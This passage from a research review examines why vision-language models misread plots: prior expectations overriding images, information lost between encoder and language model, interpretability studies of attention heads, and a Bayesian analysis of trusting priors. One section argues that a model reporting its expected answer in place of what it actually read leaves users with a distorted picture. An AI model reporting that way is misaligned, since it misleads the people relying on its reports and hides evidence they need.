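Posit also found that models sometimes made the faults harder to see by adding, unprompted, a fitted straight line and a shaded band showing its uncertainty. Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, compared scores on plots with and without the line and band. The two leading models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5, both scored roughly 25% without them. With them, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below 10% and Fable 5 scored 0%. Nearly every other model also did worse with the line.

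The simplest explanation is that the line and band cover some of the points. In the cholesterol plot, a fitted line might also make a row of aligned points look like part of the drawing. Or the model may treat the line as a summary, describing it and focusing less on the data. But the models chose when to add a line, and they may have done so more often on plots whose faults were already hard to notice. Drawing every plot with and without the line would show how much of the drop the line causes.

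### Missing a fault without a picture

Difficulty reading plots can't fully explain why models miss faults in data, because they also miss them in plain text. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, planted faults in tables and asked models questions such as what the average taxi fare per mile was. The models received each table as text, with no plot, and were told to watch for five kinds of fault. When it could run Python code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables. Its accuracy fell to 83% when the tables contained outliers, 51% when values were missing, and 41% when entries contradicted each other, such as a trip that ended before it began.

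Gu and colleagues graded only the final answer, so a model that noticed a fault but corrected it wrongly would still count as failing. They also saw models apply routine steps, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong with the table. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) similarly reports that current models can identify some faults within a single column but are unreliable when a fault involves several columns.

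The agents in bluffbench2 could also have run more code. A simple summary of the data often reveals a stuck sensor or a change of units, whether or not the fault is visible in the plot. So an agent that misses such a fault has failed both to see it and to check the data.

### Fine detail in other charts

The best models of 2026 also misread fine detail in tests that aren't designed to exploit their expectations. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 questions that professionals wrote about charts from their own fields, including survival curves, contour maps and candlestick charts of share prices. Experts set an acceptable range for many of the answers. On one contour map, any wind speed from 140 to 150 miles per hour might count as correct.

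The best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, answered 45% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5, the two models with the highest scores on altered famous datasets, scored 36% and 35%. Garre and colleagues found that the failures were concentrated in visual perception, including misreading values on sparsely labelled axes and missing details.

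Longer reasoning usually helped a little. Of the 12 models tested at two reasoning settings, 11 did better at the higher setting, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. Garre and colleagues argue that longer reasoning can't correct a wrong reading of a chart. The scores overstate how often models misread professional charts in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed. Some questions also require knowledge of specialist conventions, so a model can see the chart correctly and still answer wrong.

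Even when a model reads the chart correctly, it can draw the wrong conclusion. *DataVista* (2026), a test built on videos that present data through charts, sorts 120 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro by cause. In 47.5% of them, the model had the relevant frames but misperceived them. In another 37.5%, it extracted the facts but misjudged what they were evidence for. In two of the 120 cases, it ignored a restriction on which source to use, for instance by giving a revenue target from the narration when the question asked about the chart. These two cases resemble those in which a model's prior expectation overrides the chart, except that the competing answer came from the narration rather than from training.

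### Do long sessions bring the old error back?

In Posit's reverse test, the model transforms the data and the testers secretly undo the change before the plot appears. The models noticed that their transformation was missing, so they must have detected at least roughly what the plot showed, and they reported the conflict. This suggests that by mid-2026 expectations had much less influence on how models reported large patterns.

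The test has a weakness when the data are familiar, though. Undoing the transformation restores the original relationship, which a model would also describe from memory without looking at the plot. The plot and the textbook pattern then both contradict the expectation created by the model's own code, whereas in the original `mtcars` test the plot contradicted only the textbook pattern. Invented data with neutral names would avoid this problem, because the model would have no pattern to remember.

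Couch and Altman's June warning about long, messy conversations is hard to reconcile with their July report that the old trick broadly failed in longer sessions. Neither post gives a score for reversed trends in such conversations.

The June post and the July statement can probably be reconciled. The June post discusses surprising evidence and subtle faults together and refers to measurements from tests Posit was about to release, so it may have been describing early results from bluffbench2, where the main difficulty is that the faults are faint. The July statement deserves more weight on reversed trends because it describes a specific attempt to reproduce the error.

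Neither post shows what happens in very long sessions. In June, Couch and Altman had in mind agents that interpret plots hundreds of turns into a conversation, with tens of thousands of tokens of instructions, but bluffbench2 has only a few turns before the critical plot. Opus 4.8's success with the fifty aligned points suggests that a little clutter doesn't hide a clear pattern, but an expectation that builds up over a day's work could be harder to overcome.

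### Information lost on the way to the language model

A model uses several components to read a plot, and information can be lost between them. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) looked for the point of failure in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated scatterplots of 1 to 16 coloured shapes at random positions on a small grid, then asked simple questions, such as how many points there were or where the red square was. These plots gave the models no reason to expect a particular answer, so any error was in reading or calculation.

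All three models counted a single point correctly every time and failed every time with 16 points. To trace where the information about the points was lost, Tartaglini and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. Probes on the image encoder recovered the points' positions with 100% accuracy in every model. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply once the information entered the language model and never recovered. In Llama 3.2, it rose gradually through the language model but never reached the encoder's level. InternVL3 kept most of the information throughout.

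At least two of these models, then, seem to go wrong when information passes from the image encoder to the language model. The encoder's output contains the positions, but the language model doesn't fully recover them. Tartaglini and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Another of their experiments supports this explanation more directly, because Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision answered the simple questions much more accurately when given the correct coordinates as text.

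Tartaglini and colleagues also tested models on overall patterns in plots of 16 to 128 points. They asked whether the correlation was above 0.5, which cluster a point belonged to, what kind of curve fitted best, and where the outlier was. Giving the models the exact coordinates made them less accurate on all four tasks. These tasks are much closer to the ones in bluffbench, and they evidently require more than an accurate list of points. Training on up to 100,000 examples raised the models' average accuracy from 54–67% to 78–86%, so lack of practice explains part of the problem but not all of it.

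An earlier study by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, also found that language models leave usable information in the encoder's output. They built a model on CLIP, a widely used image encoder that on its own matched charts to captions hardly better than chance. Training the rest of the model on charts while keeping the encoder fixed raised average accuracy across several chart tests from 26% to 53%, so the encoder must have been supplying far more information than the model had been using. Swapping in an encoder trained on charts added nearly 3 points. Liu and colleagues still call the encoder a critical bottleneck because it limits how much training the other parts can help, but in their system the larger gain came from making better use of the information the original encoder already supplied.

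These results may not apply to Claude, GPT or Gemini. The open models studied are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody outside the companies can run the same probes on commercial models. The baseline results also show that the commercial models of late 2025 rarely lost a simple trend between the image and the answer. Visual information being passed on poorly within a model more plausibly explains why it misses thirty aligned points than why it reports the opposite trend for a whole cloud of points.

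### When both causes are present

Many models do both. In CVLAT, a test in which every chart contradicts a known fact, GPT-5.5 failed to give the chart's answer about twice as often with the real names as without them, so difficulty reading the charts and interference from the names contributed about equally. Grok 4.20 failed on most charts even without the names.

The two causes also reinforce each other. A model that can't make out a chart has little except its own knowledge to answer from, so failing to read the chart can itself produce the expected answer. Freedman and Shah's account of human graph reading similarly predicts that expectations matter most when the display is hard to read. This may explain many of Grok 4.20's factual answers. It doesn't explain the 2025 models' answers about diamonds, because a copy of the same model could read the plot.

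Behaviour alone can't establish whether a model registered the pattern when it gave a particular wrong reply. The second copy's success shows that the model could read the plot without the conversation, but not that the main model would have done so during it. Settling that requires looking inside a model while it answers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with two small Qwen models that had given the familiar count for an altered picture. In roughly half of the smaller model's errors and 62.5% of the larger one's, a probe could read the correct count partway through the network, before the familiar count became dominant.

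## What happens inside the model when image and prior disagree?

When a model's parameters are public, researchers can read the numbers it computes while answering, copy them from one run into another, or delete some of them. Studies using these methods have given a fairly detailed account of one kind of conflict, in which a familiar object has the wrong colour. Most of these studies use open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. None of them use charts, so they are only indirect evidence about how a commercial assistant describes a reversed `mtcars` plot.

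### Following a blue strawberry through the network

The language-model part of a vision-language model is a stack of layers, between 26 and 42 in the small models that researchers usually study. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to these numbers. *Attention heads* add information from other tokens. An *MLP*, a small network inside each layer, works on one token at a time and seems to supply much of the model's factual knowledge. The model uses the list for the last input token to pick the next word.

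Suppose the picture shows a blue strawberry and the question is "What color is this strawberry?" One head might carry "blue" from the image tokens to the last token, while an MLP adds "red" because the subject is a strawberry. The final list then partly supports both answers, and the model gives the stronger one.

| Method | What the researcher does | With the blue strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| Early decoding | Converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into words, as if it were the last layer | "Red" might lead at layer 18 and "blue" at layer 28 |
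| Activation patching | Copies numbers from one run into the same place in another | A head's output from a run that ended in "blue" might turn another run's "red" into "blue" |
| Ablation | Removes a component's output, for example by setting it to zero | If "red" becomes "blue", the answer "red" depended on that component |
| Steering | Adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream | The added numbers might push the answer towards the picture or towards general knowledge |

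Early decoding only estimates which answer is ahead at a given layer. The other three methods change the computation, so they can show what an answer depends on.

### An answer that changes between layers

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual-Counterfact, the picture set that most of this research relies on. They chose objects with a well-known colour, used a model to estimate which colours were likely for each, and recoloured the object in one of the least likely colours. The set has 575 recoloured objects and 877 pictures with a reversed size relation, such as a fly larger than a strawberry, along with an ordinary version of each.

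Three models with 7 billion parameters answered two kinds of question about pictures of recoloured objects. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", they gave the displayed colour 82% to 84% of the time. When asked "What color are most strawberries?", they should have ignored the picture and answered "red", but they gave the usual colour for only 38% to 47% of the recoloured objects, compared with 84% to 87% for ordinary pictures. The recoloured pictures misled the models about facts they knew, which is the opposite of a prior overriding the image.

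On the "most" question, early decoding showed that the usual colour gained strength in LLaVA-NeXT's middle and later layers before the displayed colour overtook it near the end. The lead changed at least once on 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour items, but on only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. A late switch from knowledge to picture therefore describes LLaVA-NeXT well, but not Janus-Pro.

To build steering vectors, Golovanevsky and colleagues showed a model the recoloured pictures with each question. They recorded the model's activations at the last token, averaged them over the pictures for each question, and subtracted the "most" average from the "this" average. Adding the difference at several middle-to-late layers should push the model towards the picture, and subtracting it should push the model towards general knowledge. The table gives the share of initially wrong answers that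 each push changed as intended.

| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards knowledge | Size, towards picture | Size, towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

Pushing towards the picture worked better in every case, with averages of 92.5% for colour and 74.6% for size. Golovanevsky and colleagues think size is harder to steer because the model must find two objects and compare them.

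These rates cover only answers that were wrong to begin with, so they leave out any correct answers that the same intervention would make wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted both kinds of change when they tried two steering methods on 293 recoloured pictures. In their best result, on InternVL2, steering corrected 14 of the roughly 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 correct ones, which raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4%.

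### Heads that favour the picture or stored knowledge

A steering vector changes the whole residual stream and doesn't identify the components responsible. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for those components in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, using odder pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun. For that picture, LLaVA-NeXT had to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, it gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. Across 436 such items, the model gave the commonsense word the higher probability only 27% of the time with the picture.

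Ortu and colleagues decoded the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads separately. They selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the commonsense word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the word matching the picture. Both groups were concentrated in the last layers. The picture-favouring heads gave 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 29% for the commonsense-favouring heads.

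When the researchers then weakened the first group's attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text, the model preferred the commonsense word 74% of the time. The opposite adjustment lowered the figure to 16%, while adjusting 100 random heads made little difference. The picture-favouring heads don't seem to be needed for ordinary vision, because reducing their attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of whether an object is present.

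In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues asked which heads a model needs to answer from the image and which it needs to answer from prior knowledge. They showed five models the Visual-Counterfact colour pictures, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the strawberry is "here" and what colour a strawberry "usually" is. For each model, they kept only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly, leaving 73 to 212 of 467. Each remaining picture provides two runs with the same image but different answers, such as "blue" and "red".

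The researchers copied numbers between these runs at the last token, in both directions. Copying from the "here" run into the "usually" run tests whether a component can bring in the picture's answer. Copying the other way tests whether it can bring in the knowledge answer. To measure the effect, they took *D*, the model's raw score for "red" minus its raw score for "blue":

restoration score = (*D* after patching − *D* of the receiving run) ÷ (*D* of the source run − *D* of the receiving run)

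Suppose *D* is 4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "here" run. Copying one head's output from "here" into "usually" lowers *D* from 4 to 1. The restoration score is (1 − 4) ÷ (−6 − 4) = 0.3, so this head alone accounts for 30% of the difference between the runs. The answer is still "red" because *D* is still positive. The score would be 1 if the patch reproduced the whole difference and 0 if it left *D* unchanged.

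Lietzow and colleagues first copied the whole residual stream from one run to the other, one layer at a time. Copying from the "here" run into the other run began to change at least half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying the other way. Lietzow and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer from the picture is available first and that an answer from knowledge needs further computation.

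They then copied single heads. Most scored near zero in both directions. Only 2.5% to 4.8% stood out, mainly in the second half of the network, and some of these work against the copied answer. Between 8 and 24 heads per model promote it, or roughly 2% to 4% of all heads.

Removing all the promoting heads at once changed 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based answers to the displayed colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the picture-based answers. The effect can evidently depend largely on one head or be spread over many. In the smallest PaliGemma model, removing a single head changed 59% of the knowledge-based answers, whereas in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model no single head changed more than about 9%.

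The heads seem to be of two kinds. A few in the late layers are *writing heads*, whose output can be decoded directly into the colour words. The others are mostly *routing heads*, which contain no readable answer but affect which information reaches the later layers. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, many heads shift attention from the image to the text when the question contains "usually". In PaliGemma, their attention hardly shifts, and the information they pass on changes instead.

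The same analysis on pictures with other kinds of oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand, found most of the same promoting heads. Removing the promoting heads changed 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of picture-based ones. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, with only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model.

### How far "vision by default" holds

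Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model answers from the picture by default, and answers from prior knowledge only when a few heads override this default. But they found those heads by changing the question, so the heads may carry out the instruction to answer in general terms rather than resolve a conflict between the picture and prior knowledge.

They also ran the analysis the other way, keeping the question fixed and replacing the recoloured picture with the ordinary one, and identified many of the same heads. Removing the promoting heads found this way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the picture-based answers, and in three of the five models it changed more picture-based answers than knowledge-based ones. Lietzow and colleagues note that even 40.6% is well below 68%. Still, picture-based answers also depend on particular heads, and the asymmetry is weaker than the main result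 suggests.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept the question the same and copied activations between pictures, from a yellow banana to a blue one. Patching every token changed 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour, and nearly all of that effect came from the image tokens. Patching only the last token changed at most 1%. This low figure is consistent with the other patching results if the colour was still stored in the image tokens at the patched layer and reached the last token at a later layer.

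Their experiment also provides limited evidence about priors. After the patch, the image tokens carry information from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" matches both the prior and the patched information. The result shows where the model stores the colour, but not how it selects between a colour encoded from the image and one learned in training.

### Why do colours and counts turn out differently?

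When asked about colour, models often give the one in the picture, even if the question is about strawberries in general. When asked for a count, they often give the usual number, even if the question is about the animal in the picture, as VLMBias showed. The leading models of 2025 likewise often reported the expected trend instead of the plotted one. But the usual colour still scored higher on some pictures. In the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, the displayed colour had the higher final score on 58% to 96% of pictures.

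Different groups tested different models, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested colour, counting, shape, direction and spatial relations under one protocol. Gemma 4 31B answered 41% of the counting questions correctly, compared with about 75% across all five tasks. The counting set contained more altered pictures than average, which exaggerates the gap somewhat.

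The contrast between colour and counting may come from how directly the model encodes each feature. Researchers have partly tested this, and models do encode the count. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could recover the displayed colour with a simple linear classifier a tenth of the way through every model. For counting, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that small neural networks trained as classifiers recovered the true number well by the fifth or tenth layer, although the number the model was going to state became fully recoverable only near the end. These networks can extract information that a linear classifier can't, so the count may be present in a form that is harder for the rest of the model to use.

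When a model counts correctly, its answer depends on the image tokens. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blanking out the tokens for three black stones lowered the model's count by exactly three every time. When a picture contradicts a prior, the model may use those tokens too little. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the counted parts was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Boosting that attention in 14 open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best setting chosen for each model, so low attention to those parts accounts for a small part of the problem.

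Counting takes a model more steps than reading a colour. It can read a strawberry's colour from almost any patch of the fruit, but to count legs it has to find each one, avoid counting any twice and turn the total into a number word. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in a 28-layer Qwen model. The count stayed mainly in the image tokens until about layer 15, then moved to the text tokens between layers 15 and 22. The correct number became the top-ranked word only in the last two layers.

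In an earlier Qwen model with the same number of layers, the displayed colour typically overtook the usual colour at about layer 20. A count that emerges later has fewer layers left in which to overtake a remembered number. But the two measurements aren't equivalent, because ranking first among all words is harder than outranking one alternative. Neither study tested whether reading the image late causes the model to give the prior answer.

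Size comparisons are evidence against the idea. Comparing two objects should take more steps than naming one colour, yet reversed sizes misled models about general facts even more than wrong colours did. On the "most" question, LLaVA-NeXT gave the true size relation 32% of the time and Qwen2-VL 23%. The size results are less reliable than the colour results, though, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found signs that models partly responded to keywords such as "bigger".

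The number of steps also can't explain why the models Posit tested in 2025 reported the wrong trends, because they still reported the familiar trend when they received a written description of the plot.

A model's certainty about what it sees may affect whether it accepts a false prompt. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) used only pictures that a model had counted correctly and put a false number in the request, for example asking it to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three. With two to four objects, models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they accepted the false one up to 80% or 90% of the time. Their confidence in the true count also fell at about five objects.

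An uncertain reading thus seems easier to override, although the correlation between confidence and resistance to the competing number was modest in two models and weak in the third. The competing number came from the prompt, not from memory. If the same holds for remembered numbers, it would help explain why models give the usual count for animals with many legs, but not why they miss the third leg on a bird.

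The wording of the question is the most directly tested explanation, but ordinary rewording makes little difference. Across eight versions of the colour question, three models favoured the same answer 94% of the time. Replacing a subject's name with a general word hardly changed the counting results. The wording should also have produced the opposite pattern, since "usually" signals a question about prior knowledge and "count the legs of this animal" signals one about the picture.

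A false claim in the prompt has a much larger effect. When the prompt named the wrong colour for an object, the three models that Rudman and colleagues tested accepted it 80% to 99% of the time. Removing 3 to 10 heads per model, identified from the counting task, cut those rates to between 5% and 45%. Conflicting text can therefore change a model's answer about colour. In a data-analysis session, column names and the model's own code are also text and may similarly influence how it describes a plot, though none of these studies tested that.

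Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures that a model had answered correctly, which removed all the cases that resemble a prior override. The filter didn't create the preference for the picture, because the models named the displayed colour on at least 86% of the recoloured pictures before any filtering. But it does limit the findings to heads that support an answer from prior knowledge when the question asks for one. No experiment here shows that these heads also produce an unrequested "four" for a picture of a five-legged dog.

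Wang and colleagues came closest to testing how the prior affects answers about both colours and counts. They hid the image tokens that most clearly represented the familiar subject, such as those that decoded to "peacock" in a picture of a three-legged peacock. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose by 14 points on counting and 15 on colour, and Gemma 4 31B's rose by 18 and 9. Hiding the same number of random tokens helped less. Recognising the subject evidently makes the usual answer more likely in both tasks, and the effect is about equal in the Qwen model. The most plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is therefore that models read counts less reliably than colours. The wrong trends of 2025 need another explanation, and the text of the conversation is a better candidate.

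### Can internal signals reveal reliance on a prior?

If a model's internal numbers differed when it relied on a prior, software could warn the user. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, using questions about medical images and academic subjects. A mirage is a model's description of a missing image.

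The researchers asked the model each question with and without its picture. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the picture "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer without the picture, they labelled the reply with the picture "non-mirage-like". They also reworded each question four times and paired replies that had different labels but were about the same picture. This kept a classifier from succeeding just by recognising the topic.

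Linear classifiers trained on the residual stream identified the label 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the reply scored 58% to 67% for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The residual stream therefore contains some information that the text doesn't, but a warning based on it would often be wrong. On one set of medical questions, its advantage over the text for Ovis was barely one percentage point.

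Accuracy rose to between 71% and 97% when the classifier received the difference between the model's internal numbers with the picture and without it. This result is less impressive than it looks because the labels came from comparing replies with and without the picture, and anyone who has run the question both ways can make that comparison directly.

The labels also don't quite measure whether a model ignored the picture. A model whose prior is that fuel economy falls with horsepower would probably give much the same reply about the true `mtcars` data with or without the plot, so the label would be "mirage-like" even if the model had read every point correctly.

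Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Their evidence is that the classifiers worked best on radiology questions, where the text helps little with the answer. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they didn't alter the internal numbers to see whether the answers changed. Training the classifiers on conflict items would give cleaner labels, because a reply based on the prior would then differ from one based on the picture.

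## When is it reasonable to trust a prior over a plot?

Readers who sometimes misread plots shouldn't always trust what they think they see. If a plot of `mtcars` appears to show fuel economy rising with horsepower, either the data are unusual or the reader has made a mistake, and the mistake may be more likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the point at which a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

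### When a misreading is the likelier explanation

Suppose a plot shows either the expected pattern or its reverse, and the reader gets it wrong with probability *e* in both cases. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, write Bayes' rule in a form that suits this problem. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. A reading of "reversed" has probability *e* if the plot shows the expected pattern and 1 − *e* if it shows the reverse. With all odds stated in favour of the expected pattern,

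odds after reading "reversed" = prior odds × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

The expected pattern is still the better guess if the result is above 1, which happens when

prior odds > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

With a 10% error rate, the threshold is 9 to 1. A reader who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the expected pattern and reads the plot as reversed ends at 99 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 11 to 1, so the expected pattern is still much more likely. With a 0.1% error rate, the threshold is 999 to 1, and the same reader ends at about 10 to 1 in favour of the reversal.

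The first case is easier to picture with 1,000 plots.

| | Reader sees the expected pattern | Reader sees the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 990 plots show the expected pattern | 891 | 99 |
| 10 plots show the reverse | 1 | 9 |

Of the 108 plots that look reversed, 99 have been misread. A reader who always reported what they saw would be wrong about 100 of the 1,000 plots, while one who always gave the expected answer would be wrong about only 10.

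Whether this defence excuses the models of 2025 depends on how often they misread plots and how strong their prior is. The models that Altman and Couch tested misdescribed up to 15% of the plots with meaningless labels. At a 15% error rate, prior odds of 6 to 1 would be enough to outweigh the plot, and knowledge of cars easily justifies higher odds than that. But those plots included curves and other shapes, and models probably mistake a clear rise for a fall much less often than they misdescribe a curve, which would raise the odds needed.

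The prior odds also have to describe the plot, and people can easily overstate them by thinking about cars instead. An analyst may be almost certain that powerful cars use more fuel and still know that colleagues recode columns and mix up units. If this reverses one plot in fifty, the prior odds that a plot shows the expected pattern are 49 to 1, however certain the analyst is about cars. With a 1% error rate in reading plots, a reading of "reversed" would then make the reversal about twice as likely as the expected pattern.

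A single error rate is also not enough to judge reports of faint patterns. Suppose a model reports 30% of the real faults in a set of plots and reports a fault in 1% of the clean ones. It misses most faults, but when it reports one, the likelihood ratio is 30 to 1 in favour of a real fault. So a poor overall score is no reason to dismiss a surprising observation.

### Why the best guess can be a bad report

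Suppose a model reads 1,000 plots, ten of which reverse the expected result, and misreads 10% of them. If it always reports its best guess, it will give the expected answer every time, because even a reading of "reversed" only lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1. It will be right about 99% of the plots, but its answers won't depend on the plots at all, and it will miss all ten reversals. If it reports what it reads instead, it will be right about only 90% of the plots but catch nine of the ten reversals. It will also raise 99 false alarms, which leaves the user with 108 plots to check instead of 1,000.

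A user who doesn't know how the model arrived at its answer is even worse off. Suppose the user also starts at 99 to 1, and the model reads "reversed" but reports the expected pattern. The user treats the report as an independent reading with a 10% error rate and multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which gives 891 to 1. The model's actual reading should have lowered the odds to 11 to 1. The user now puts the chance of a reversal at about 0.1%, when it should have risen from 1% to about 8%. The user's estimate leaves out the model's reading and counts the prior twice, once through the model's answer and once through the user's own judgement.

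People can make the same mistake when they exchange opinions. In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Salamon and Rayhawk imagine two people discussing how talented Jack is. One thinks he is amazing, and the other rates him somewhat lower. If the second person knows Jack well, the first should lower their opinion. If the second has seen only a little of Jack's work and it looked amazing, the first should raise theirs. The second person's conclusion is the same in both cases, so the first can't tell from it alone whether to raise or lower their own opinion.

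The cost of each kind of mistake matters too. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives the usual rule for turning a probability into a decision:

act if probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At odds of 11 to 1 against, a reversal has a probability of one in twelve, or about 8%. If missing a real reversal would be 20 times as bad as checking for one that isn't there, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a reversal is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The user should therefore check the data, even though the expected pattern is much more likely. A model that reports only its best guess makes this decision for the user, usually without information about how bad each error would be.

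### Should surprising evidence count for less?

Psychologists and philosophers have argued over a similar question about people since 1979, when Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. According to MacCoun, each student read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared states and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. For half the students, the researchers swapped which method led to which finding. Students rated whichever study agreed with them as better, regardless of its method, and reported that their original views had grown stronger.

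Jonathan Koehler found a similar effect in 1993. He gave people weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues and then showed them studies. They rated the studies that agreed with those beliefs more highly, especially when the beliefs were strong. Experts on both sides of the debate about extrasensory perception did the same, and the effect was larger among sceptics than parapsychologists.

Lord, Ross and Lepper saw nothing wrong with giving less credence to a study that contradicts a well-founded belief, since such a study is more likely to be flawed. They objected that the students then used the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified treating one study leniently and the other harshly, so each student was double counting.

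In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly objects even to the milder practice of discounting evidence because it conflicts with a belief. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree. Someone who believes the first one consulted and then discounts the second will reach a different conclusion depending on which they happened to consult first. Kelly thinks the order shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe.

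The Bayesian calculation passes this test because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Starting from even odds, a reading of "rises" and an equally reliable reading of "falls" cancel out. The calculation also shows how much discounting is legitimate. In the 99-to-1 case, the reader can conclude with a probability of 11 in 12 that the "reversed" reading is a mistake, but their odds must still fall from 99-to-1 to 11-to-1. A reader who discards the reading as a mistake and stays at 99-to-1 has used the prior twice.

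Jern and colleagues show that people on opposing sides can sometimes both grow more confident from the same evidence without making an error. In the simplest case, where two people agree about how the evidence depends on the hypothesis, the evidence must move them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if another factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. The students may have assumed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. With plots, the other factor is often whether someone has altered the data. A clearly rising `mtcars` plot is strong evidence that somebody has changed the table, so it is only weak evidence about cars.

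MacCoun accepts that reasonable people can start from different priors, but notes that much of the research shows bias in how people judge the strength of the evidence. In one experiment, students who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme linked to disease were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as those who tested negative. Repeating the test could be sensible, but the students who tested positive also rated the disease as less serious and more common, which the result gave them no reason to do.

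Kelly defends examining unwelcome evidence more closely. A flaw in an argument is real even if someone looked for it only because they disliked the conclusion. The 1,000 plots support this, since rechecking the 108 that look reversed would uncover 99 misreadings, while rechecking the other 892 would uncover one. But Kelly adds that people who know they look harder for flaws on one side should be less confident in their long-held beliefs, because the evidence they have collected is probably lopsided.

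Physics offers examples of both uses of scrutiny. When Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight, he set aside data from one telescope that showed less bending than Einstein predicted. He argued that a fault in the telescope had made the bending look smaller, although he had no direct evidence of one. Because he gave this argument, Strevens, in *The Essential Subjectivity of Science*, calls the decision controversial but not arbitrary. It is harder to defend what physicists did when they measured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan. According to Richard Feynman, quoted in BenZvi's *Physics 403*, they searched for errors when their value was far above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close. Millikan's value was too low, so the published values rose gradually instead of going straight to the correct one. A model that rereads a surprising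 plot only until it gets the expected answer would make the same mistake.

People sometimes give their priors little weight when they look at plots. In one experiment by Karduni and colleagues, 212 people recorded their beliefs before and after seeing plots of 100 points. When a plot differed sharply from what they had expected, their new beliefs were closer to those of someone with no prior than to the Bayesian result for their own prior. The team's next experiment, unlike this one, was designed to contradict people, and in it conflicting plots changed beliefs less.

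### When a document contradicts memory

Models face the same choice with text when a search returns a document that contradicts what they learned in training. The document may be wrong or malicious, but what the model learned may also be out of date.

How readily a model accepts a document depends heavily on how the document is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier results that seem to contradict each other. In a 2021 study, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage. In a 2024 study, models followed fluent, coherent false passages 96% of the time. In a newer result, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also received a highly plausible passage that contradicted the answer.

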